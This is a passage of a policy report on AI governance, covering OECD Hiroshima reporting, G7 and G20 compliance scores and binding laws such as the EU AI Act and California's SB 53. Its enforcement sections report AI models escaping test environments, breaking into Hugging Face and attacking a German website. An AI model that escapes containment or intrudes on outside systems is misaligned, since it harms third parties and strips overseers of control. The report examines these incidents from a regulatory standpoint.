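Nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report. The framework's rules require one every 12 months, although the announcement of version 2.0 only "invited" organisations to update theirs annually. The OECD still had all nine old reports on its website, which is useful for the record but suggests that reporting late has few consequences.

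French organisations filed ten of the 35 new reports, the most from any country, after filing none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris, which suggests that a determined host can recruit companies. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy filed a report in either round, and neither did Meta or Elon Musk's xAI.

Anthropic's new report is for the second quarter of 2026, so it presumably predates the summer's escapes from test environments. OpenAI's is for the third quarter, when the Hugging Face break-in took place. Under an annual timetable, Anthropic's next report might not appear until mid-2027 unless the OECD asks for an extra one.

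The OECD planned a second review to analyse the reports it received by 1 September. That review does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### A comparison with the White House commitments

The American companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 had no questionnaire to fill in, so outsiders had to look for evidence that the companies had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company used outside testers. The researchers searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each test where they found enough evidence.

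The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Anthropic was one of six companies that scored at least 60%, even though its Hiroshima report was brief, which is another reason not to judge a company by the length of its report.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but they could confirm that they have a programme against insider threats without describing how it works.

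The Hiroshima framework fixes one of the problems the study identified by giving companies a regular place to account for their promises. It includes direct questions about access to model weights and insider threats. However, only seven of the 16 companies have ever filed a Hiroshima report. The study also called for precise commitments and a way for the public to verify them, and the framework provides neither.

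### The case for learning from peers

Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, defended the framework by arguing that common reference points help good practice spread, reduce differences between national rules and encourage smaller firms to adopt AI. A start-up without a safety team could, for example, read how Google or Microsoft organises its testing and copy the parts it can afford. This defence does not depend on the framework exposing companies' failures.

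Several participants said that writing the report had helped them internally, by making technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what. This is plausible, and the benefit doesn't depend on outsiders reading the report. But the evidence is participants' own accounts, and nobody has measured whether their systems became safer.

Participants "strongly object" to ranking the reports, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The objection is partly reasonable, since a company that admits a safeguard failed could rank below one that doesn't, which would teach companies not to disclose failures. The OECD has not ranked the reports so far, but companies still haven't been very candid. Peers learn most from failures and numbers, and Bogen and colleagues found little of either in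 the first round.

The same article describes transparency as "becoming a norm, not an exception", but 20 volunteers are weak evidence for that claim. Saeri and colleagues studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed.

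Climate reporting offers some hope, because it also began with voluntary reports that were hard to compare and only later gained a common format. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors once they were legally required to report them. Most Hiroshima reporters, however, are voluntarily describing procedures rather than reporting a quantity.

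### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

The G7 has tried to spread the Hiroshima Process to other governments through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By January 2026 the group had 57 member countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. A separate Partners' Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps member governments apply the Process and encourages developers to report. G7 ministers in Paris welcomed the Friends Group's March 2026 action plan.

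The Friends Group brings many more countries into the Process than the G7's seven, but organisations from 13 of its members may not be able to use the reporting framework. These members include Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, which do not belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI and have not adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Three others, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, might qualify through the EU. Bogen and colleagues recommended admitting organisations from every Friends Group country. The OECD could do this with little extra work, since it does not have to verify what organisations report.

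## Do governments keep their summit commitments on AI?

Governments mostly keep their summit commitments on AI, by the best-known measure. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gave the G7 88% for each of the two AI commitments it assessed from the 2025 summit. Its sister group gave the G20 100% for an AI commitment made in New Delhi in 2023. But these scores record only whether each government took some action that fits the commitment, and many of the commitments require very little. By mid-2026 the G7 group had not scored any commitment to make advanced models safer.

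### From a declaration to a percentage

The analysts first search the leaders' texts for commitments. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) defines a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" to work towards a target. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic, 2000) already used the same words.

The group counts commitments generously. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) lists the G7's AI commitments, including "We will power AI now and into the future", which contains no date or amount. The group can also count one sentence as several commitments. At Charlevoix in 2018, the leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals in developing AI, and the group counted this as three.

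Counts are therefore approximate, even within the group. *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) counts 150 commitments on all subjects at the 2025 Kananaskis summit, while *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) counts 148.

The analysts then choose a small sample, such as 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis. They try to reflect the whole agenda and the host's priorities, and they prefer measurable commitments that governments can at least partly fulfil within a year. This suits an annual report, but it favours promises that governments can act on quickly.

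Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, or −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages these marks and converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

In 2025, for example, the leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The scores total 6, an average of 0.75 across the eight members. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives 0.875, or 88% after rounding.

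The 88% score does not mean that the G7 did 88% of what it promised, and it does not measure how many small firms adopted AI. A 0 converts to 50%, so the G7 would score 50% if every member started but none finished, or if four members kept the promise fully and the other four ignored it. Small differences between scores also mean little, because moving one member from 0 to +1 adds about six percentage points.

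### The G7's results

The G7's overall compliance score fell from 96% for the 2023 summit (Hazra and Bisagni, *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, 2024) to 92% for 2024 (Rudolph and MacKellar, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, 2025) and 80% for 2025. Part of the fall may come from the sample, which covered different promises each year. American scores fell from 98% to 75% and then 73%, but Japan's also fell, from 93% to 90% and then 65%, so the change of government in Washington cannot be the whole explanation.

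The table shows the AI commitments that Kirton counts at each summit and the ones the group scored. G7 leaders made none in 2020 or 2022.

| Summit | AI commitments | What the group scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Retraining workers | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Sharing AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Rallying partners around "human centric" AI | 94% |
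| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Setting up the Hiroshima Process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Inclusive and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 48 | AI for small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | (same 48) | AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The Kananaskis figure includes 47 commitments in the AI statement and one in the chair's summary. The Apulia figure is less certain. Percentages in Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* imply about 29.

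None of the 20 promises in the main report for 2023 was about AI, so the 100% score for the Hiroshima Process comes from a separate assessment that Kirton cites. The Hiroshima promise was fairly clear and ministers kept it on time, but the score does not measure whether the Hiroshima Code made any AI system safer.

The commitment scored for 2024 was much looser. Leaders said they would "work to ensure" that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work, which requires effort but no particular result. Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0.

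Kirton averaged the first four AI scores, got 92%, and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. Including the three later scores, the average is about 91%, which is high but covers only seven of roughly 105 commitments.

Compliance on digital subjects generally is lower. Scott puts the long-run average at 74% for 22 assessed commitments, slightly below the 78% for all G7 subjects. The United Kingdom has the highest digital compliance, at 90%, and Italy the lowest, at 51%. Scott's average is a little hard to reconcile with the yearly figures, since the lowest is 72% and several are above 90%.

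For the Evian summit of June 2026, the group has so far rated the leaders' texts rather than their governments' compliance. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, analysts compared the texts with goals they had written beforehand. They gave the digital economy 72%. One of its five goals, on energy for AI, received an F because they found nothing in the texts to match it, but an F counts as 45% in this scheme. A goal on safe and reliable AI earned a B− for a passage about children using chatbots. These grades are not comparable with compliance scores, which rate what governments did after a summit.

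### What earned full marks in the G20

The G20 Research Group uses the same scale and publishes its scoring rules for each promise. In New Delhi in 2023, leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave +1 to a member that co-operated and advanced the discussions, 0 to one that only co-operated, and −1 to one that did neither. Verbal support could count as co-operation, and the action did not have to be new. All 20 members scored +1, including China, Russia and the United States.

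Argentina's full mark rested on these actions, among others:

- On 20 September 2023, ten days after the summit, it held a seminar on web accessibility and AI with a telecommunications body of the Organization of American States. Panellists, including Argentine and Colombian officials, talked about AI for people with disabilities and the need to agree on regulation.
- In October it held a conference on AI and digital sovereignty, which covered possible rules for South America.
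- In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI by consensus.
- In May it joined the Hiroshima Process Friends Group and took part in adopting the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI.

The September seminar was the third in a series, so Argentina would probably have held it even if the leaders had never met. The October conference came only a month after the summit, and its organisers may well have started planning before it. The UN resolution is weak evidence about Argentina, because every other UN member could claim the same credit. The actions in May are more substantial, since a government has to decide to join a group or support a treaty text. But under the rules, the seminar alone was arguably enough for +1, because it involved another government and the participants discussed regulation.

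Argentina did worse under a stricter rule. None of the 13 promises that the group scored from the 2024 Rio summit was about AI. The nearest concerned the transparency of digital platforms. For that promise, Wu and Kaur required "strong action" in meetings with both platforms and other stakeholders, such as reaching a consensus on privacy safeguards. They counted attending a meeting as only moderate action if there was no evidence of what the member had said there. Wu and Kaur listed at least eight Argentine actions, most of them meetings, and gave the country a score of 0.

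The G20 as a whole scored 79% on this promise, compared with 100% on the AI promise made in New Delhi. The promises were different, so some of the gap may reflect differences in effort. But many governments would probably have scored lower on the New Delhi promise if the analysts had required evidence of what each one contributed.

The G20 scored 70% across the 13 Rio commitments assessed, with the United States last at 27%. Few G20 commitments concern AI. Warren (2024), in *The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments*, classed eight of the 174 made in Rio as digital. Kirton counted five on AI among the 195 made in Johannesburg the following year, and called most of them unambitious.

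### Would governments have acted anyway?

Vague promises are presumably easier to keep, and the AI scores fit that. A promise to hold discussions scored 100%. The lowest score from Kananaskis, 31%, went to a more specific promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria. That score is puzzling, though, because the leaders at Evian reaffirmed a roadmap with almost the same name, so the G7 had evidently produced one.

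The group's figures on energy show the opposite pattern. According to an article in G7 France: The Évian Summit, a volume published for the 2026 meeting, members scored 86% on energy promises with strongly binding wording and 81% on those with weakly binding wording. Promises with deadlines scored 88%. This may be because governments accept firm wording and deadlines mainly for things they have already decided to do. If so, the figures do not show that firmer wording makes governments act.

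It is even harder to tell whether a summit promise caused the action. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to "sustain" investment in AI for small firms, so a government could keep the promise by continuing an existing programme. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* describes the investments that members reported to one another as "existing and planned". Canada reported $174 million over three years for adoption programmes. This money may help many firms, but the G7 cannot take credit for spending that a government had already planned.

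The Toronto analysts count only actions taken after a summit ends. This excludes earlier announcements but still includes actions that were planned before the summit. A better test would score similar countries outside the G7 by the same rules. If South Korea and Australia also earned +1 for helping small firms adopt AI, the G7 promise would explain little of what its members did.

### The case for keeping score

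The method has strengths. The analysts list each action with its date and source, so readers can dispute a score, as they might with Argentina's. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Studies* index includes reports on every summit since 1996 and a public coding manual. For each promise, the group applies the same rules to all members. It also invites corrections and can change a score when new evidence appears.

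The work is voluntary and receives no direct funding, which protects it from pressure but limits what the analysts can check. They rely on public documents and news reports, and used Google Translate for Argentina. A government may therefore score lower than it deserves if it publishes little, or publishes in a language few analysts read.

At least one leader has noticed the scores. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen open their 2025 report with a quotation from Angela Merkel, the German chancellor who hosted the 2015 summit. She cited a G7 compliance rate of about 80%, was pleased with Germany's 87%, and said the leaders would check their progress again the next year, under Japan's presidency. A public score gives governments a reason to have something to show after a year, even something as small as a seminar. The scoring method is probably more useful for identifying governments that do nothing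 than for measuring how much the others achieve.

### The safety promises without a score

We would learn more about safety from some of the promises that analysts did not score. At Charlevoix, leaders promised to "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes". This was the G7 leaders' first promise about human control of AI, and analysts could have checked it by looking for the guidance. They scored the promise on retraining workers instead. At Apulia, leaders promised closer co-ordination between their national AI institutes, to work towards a shared understanding of risk management. Analysts could have checked that too, but they chose the promise about inclusive work.

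The group had fewer commitments on risk to choose from for Kananaskis. Kirton found that 21 of the 24 AI commitments in 2018 dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the 2025 AI statement recognised any. If the analysts had picked two of the 47 at random, the chance that neither recognised a risk would have been about two in three.

The annual reports also cover only leaders' promises, although ministers write most of the detail. Kirton counts 31 AI commitments from the ministers' meeting in Verona and Trento in March 2024, more than the leaders made at Apulia that June. In Paris in 2026, ministers promised to start talks on comparing risk assessments. Every participating member would probably score +1 on the Toronto scale for this promise, even if the talks never produced a shared method.

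## Which of the commitments have become binding law?

Each of the main safety commitments in the G7 and G20 texts has a counterpart in binding law somewhere, but no jurisdiction has made all of them enforceable. The European Union has gone furthest, with its AI Act of 2024. South Korea, California and China enforce some of the commitments. Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process, has an AI law without penalties, and the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and the American federal government have no general AI safety law in force. Several laws copy the OECD's definition of an AI system, but most of their duties did not come from the summit texts.

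### The duties in force

The table shows duties that applied in December 2026. The articles come from the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53 (as part of the state's Business and Professions Code) and China's 2023 measures on generative AI services.

| Commitment | EU | South Korea | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Art. 55(1)(b) | Art. 32 | § 22757.12 | Art. 17 |
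| Testing | Art. 55(1)(a) | None specific | Disclosure of tests only, § 22757.12 | Part of the Art. 17 assessment |
| Incident reporting | Art. 55(1)(c) | Monitoring and response only, Art. 32 | § 22757.13 | Illegal content only, Art. 14 |
| Security | Art. 55(1)(d) | None specific | Model weights, § 22757.12 | General network security, Art. 9 |
| Public reporting | Training content only, Art. 53(1)(d) | None specific | § 22757.12 | None specific |
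| Content labelling | Art. 50 | Art. 31 | None in SB 53 | Art. 12 |
| Human oversight | None specific | High-impact systems, Art. 34 | None specific | None specific |

These duties vary widely in strength and purpose. China's security assessment, for example, applies to services offered to the public that could sway opinion, and its main purpose is to keep out illegal or politically unwelcome content, not to stop a model from escaping a test. The row on human oversight has the fewest entries, which is consistent with how little the G7 and G20 have promised on the subject.

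### The EU's rules for the most powerful models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model falls in this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but a company can dispute the classification. The Hiroshima Code sets no such threshold.

Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full, gives the providers of these models four duties:

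- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Actions 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the Hiroshima Code cover much the same measures. The main difference is that the law uses "shall" instead of the Code's "should". The law's wording is still general, and a company could argue for a long time about what counts as "adequate".

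A separate, voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

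Signatories promise to define in advance the levels of systemic risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. The Hiroshima Code has no equivalent. Companies still propose the levels themselves, much as they do under the 2024 Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now question their choice.

The code of practice also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident. A provider has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. These periods begin when the provider learns of the model's involvement, so the six days in July 2026 before OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted.

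The EU's rules provide for less public disclosure than the Hiroshima Code. Under action 3 of the Hiroshima Code, developers should publish safety evaluations for each significant release. Under the AI Act, developers give most of that information to the regulator, which must keep it confidential, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The EU's code of practice calls for public summaries of safety documents only where they are needed to reduce systemic risk.

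### Labelling

The EU's labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need a visible label, and AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. More than 180 organisations signed a second code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

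These duties closely resemble action 7 of the Hiroshima Code, which produced modest results while it was voluntary. In 2025 the OECD found that only a few large companies had done much more than tell users about AI. A year later, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing watermarks for text and a tool to detect them, and that OpenAI was embedding "provenance signals" in content. The timing suggests that a legal deadline helped, though some companies might have done this anyway.

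Like action 7, the AI Act makes an exception for what is not technically feasible, but a company that relies on the Act's exception may have to persuade a regulator that it applies.

### What the Commission can do

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare calls these powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

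Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, is more pessimistic. He told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The first claim seems to be wrong, because Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that doesn't comply can face a fine. Scannell is more persuasive when he argues that a ban may achieve little if people can still download the model from the internet.

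The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and hear its side. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must also take account of promises the company made in a code of practice, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

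In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties. If a company offers a remedy during an investigation, the office can make that offer binding. This would turn a voluntary promise directly into a legal duty, which no G7 or G20 body can do.

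The AI Office may lack the staff to use all these powers. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, including Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

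### The parts that the EU delayed

The AI Act's most detailed rules on human control are not yet in force. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it, with a stop button or something similar. This is the EU's closest equivalent to the OECD's clause on override and shutdown. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices, and the rule was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026.

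The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The rules for uses such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

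Some delay is reasonable, because a hospital supplier can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the sixteen-month postponement also has a lasting effect, because it allows more high-risk systems to go on sale before the rules apply. Those systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

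The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. In Paris that May, G7 ministers had named sexual deepfakes as a danger, but the EU justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" applications and the harm they do to women and children.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

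The AI Act's first serious test concerns AI models that escaped from test environments over the summer. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In its requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

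In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when they broke into Hugging Face. On this reading, Article 55 did not cover OpenAI's prototype.

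There are several replies to this:

- The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. OpenAI could answer that it had planned a laboratory test and that an escape does not change what kind of test it was.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from "development", a word that seems to have little purpose if all development before release is exempt. But a company could say that the duty covers only models it has already placed on the market and is still developing.
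- The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had already stated that an exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. This helps the Commission if employees used the prototype in their daily work. It helps much less if the prototype ran only in tests.

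Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, argued that the Act should not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent reaches the real world. That is hard to dispute as policy, but a court has to apply the Act as written. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the law updated if the exemption proved too broad.

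OpenAI could also argue that it cannot be fined for the break-in, which ended on 13 July 2026, because the provision on fines did not apply until 2 August. The Commission might respond that poor risk assessment continued after 2 August, or it might rely on a later incident. An attack on a German website by OpenAI's models came to light around the beginning of September.

Anthropic's position may be weaker if any of the Claude models involved was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question for both companies is whether the Act covers rogue models that escape from tests. The Commission has an arguable case, but it could easily lose on the prototype. It would have a stronger case if it asked whether the companies' safety procedures for their released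 models were adequate and used the escapes as evidence.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, resembles the Hiroshima Process more than the EU's law. Companies are to co-operate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases of harm and give guidance. The Act does not impose fines or require model testing, so it makes no safety measure binding.

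Japan had considered a stricter law. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* discusses a concept note for a law on "responsible" AI, which the ruling Liberal Democratic Party produced in early 2024. The proposal would have put legal duties on the developers of certain large models, with penalties. The government chose encouragement instead, partly to attract investment. Japan, which launched the G7's work on advanced AI, has therefore left companies free to decide how far to follow it.

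South Korea, which belongs to the G20 but not the G7, has gone further. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose models took at least 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, must identify and reduce risks throughout the models' lifecycle and have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents. Providers must tell users when they are using generative AI and label its output. Those offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and lending, must also arrange for people to supervise it.

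South Korea therefore has a general duty of human oversight in force, while the EU's has not yet taken effect. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that ignores the risk rules would normally first receive an order to correct the problem, and could be fined only if it disobeyed.

### The United States

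The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. A 2023 executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The government's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models was binding on the company, but it concerned who could use the models and set no general safety standard.

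The most important state law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so California has come closest to turning action 3 of the Hiroshima Code into law.

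California lets companies set most of their own safety standards but legally requires them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The requirement also gives companies an incentive to promise less, and $1 million is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about a company's internal use of its models. The framework must cover the risks from that use, including a model that gets around oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incident rules are narrower, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.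 The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that this law did not require it to report the incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### Other G7 and G20 members

Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended before an election, and no general AI law has replaced it. Canada could therefore argue in 2026 for an international board to evaluate models, even though Canadian law gave the government no power to require such evaluations.

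The British government promised in 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but no such requirements are in force. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies. This testing has given Britain considerable expertise, but companies can legally decline to take part.

China has regulated AI through a series of narrower measures. It required labels on some synthetic content from January 2023, extended its rules to public generative AI services that August, and introduced a more detailed labelling system in September 2025. It has moved faster than most G7 members on labelling, but its binding rules contain much less on catastrophic risks.

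Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, with risk categories similar to the EU's, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. None of its duties is in force. India has chosen voluntary guidelines for AI in general, but in February 2026 it changed its internet rules to require labels on realistic synthetic content and faster removal of unlawful material. Labelling has spread more widely than any other duty in the table, probably because voters can see deepfakes and adding a label takes less work than months of testing.

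### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Japan had signed it by February 2025.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five signatories have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025, so it can have been in force for only part of 2026, if at all. The United States signed it under President Biden but looks very unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

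Countries that ratify the convention must have measures to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provide oversight and give people remedies. They may choose how to apply these requirements to private companies. The convention also has a research exemption, but it does not apply to tests that could interfere with human rights or democracy. This is a better rule than the EU's for experiments that might affect outsiders, though it would not obviously cover a break-in at a software company.

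### Did the summit texts cause these laws?

The strongest evidence of influence is in definitions. The AI Act's definition of an AI system repeats most of the OECD's 2023 wording, including "explicit or implicit objectives" and the list of outputs. The overlap was deliberate, since Recital 12 of the Act says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum.

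The borrowing began earlier and may have gone both ways. The Commission's April 2021 proposal took the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 text. But it also listed "content" among the outputs of AI systems, a word the OECD added only in 2023.

A definition determines which products a law covers, and a shared definition means companies do not have to analyse the same software differently in each country. It does not require anyone to make a system safer. If the OECD had written nothing, the EU would have needed another definition but would probably have adopted much the same duties.

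The Hiroshima Process cannot have caused the AI Act as a whole, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the Process began. Some influence on the Act's rules for general-purpose models is plausible, given the dates and the overlap in content. Those rules were not in the 2021 proposal. EU governments added their version in December 2022 and the European Parliament added its own in June 2023. The negotiators settled the final rules in December 2023, about six weeks after the G7 issued its Code.

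In November 2023, however, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, used the Hiroshima Process to argue for fewer binding rules. They wanted developers of large models to follow codes of conduct based on the G7's principles, without penalties at first. They largely lost that argument, since the final Act has binding rules. Governments can therefore use a voluntary code as a reason to postpone legislation as well as a model for it.

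Much of the remaining similarity may come from a common source, the White House commitments of July 2023. These already included outside testing, watermarks and protection of model weights, and the G7 borrowed heavily from them. Legislators in Brussels, Seoul and Sacramento could read the same document, and they were all reacting to the same models. However, the European Commission helped write the Hiroshima Code while it was negotiating the AI Act, so ideas may also have passed between the two texts without being cited.

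In the following table, a link is "documented" if the law or an official explanation names the earlier text, or if the law clearly copies its wording. A link is "plausible" if the dates and content fit, and "absent" if there is no good evidence of one.

| Law | Link to the OECD | Link to G7 or G20 texts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documented | Plausible for general-purpose models, otherwise absent | Definition and recital 12; rules on large models agreed in December 2023 |
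| EU code of practice | Plausible | Plausible | The Act tells its drafters to consider "international approaches" |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Plausible | Plausible | Article 13 calls for guidelines in line with international norms |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Documented | Plausible | Definition; similar risk duties, though the first bills date from 2020 |
| California's SB 53 | Documented | Absent | Definition, perhaps copied from earlier state law |
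| New York's RAISE Act | Documented | Absent | Definition; its duties resemble those of SB 53 |
| China's measures | Absent | Absent | Labelling rules older than the Hiroshima Code |
| India's labelling rules | Absent | Absent | A response to deepfakes |
| Council of Europe convention | Documented | Documented | Explanatory report cites the OECD definition and the G7's Hiroshima statements |

The link to Japan's Act is probably stronger than the table suggests, because Japan's government led the Hiroshima Process and would naturally count it among the international norms. The G7's influence is easiest to see in that Act, which has no penalties, and in a convention that leaves enforcement to each country. The EU AI Act has much larger penalties, but most of it had been drafted before the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima.

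## What can non-binding commitments achieve?

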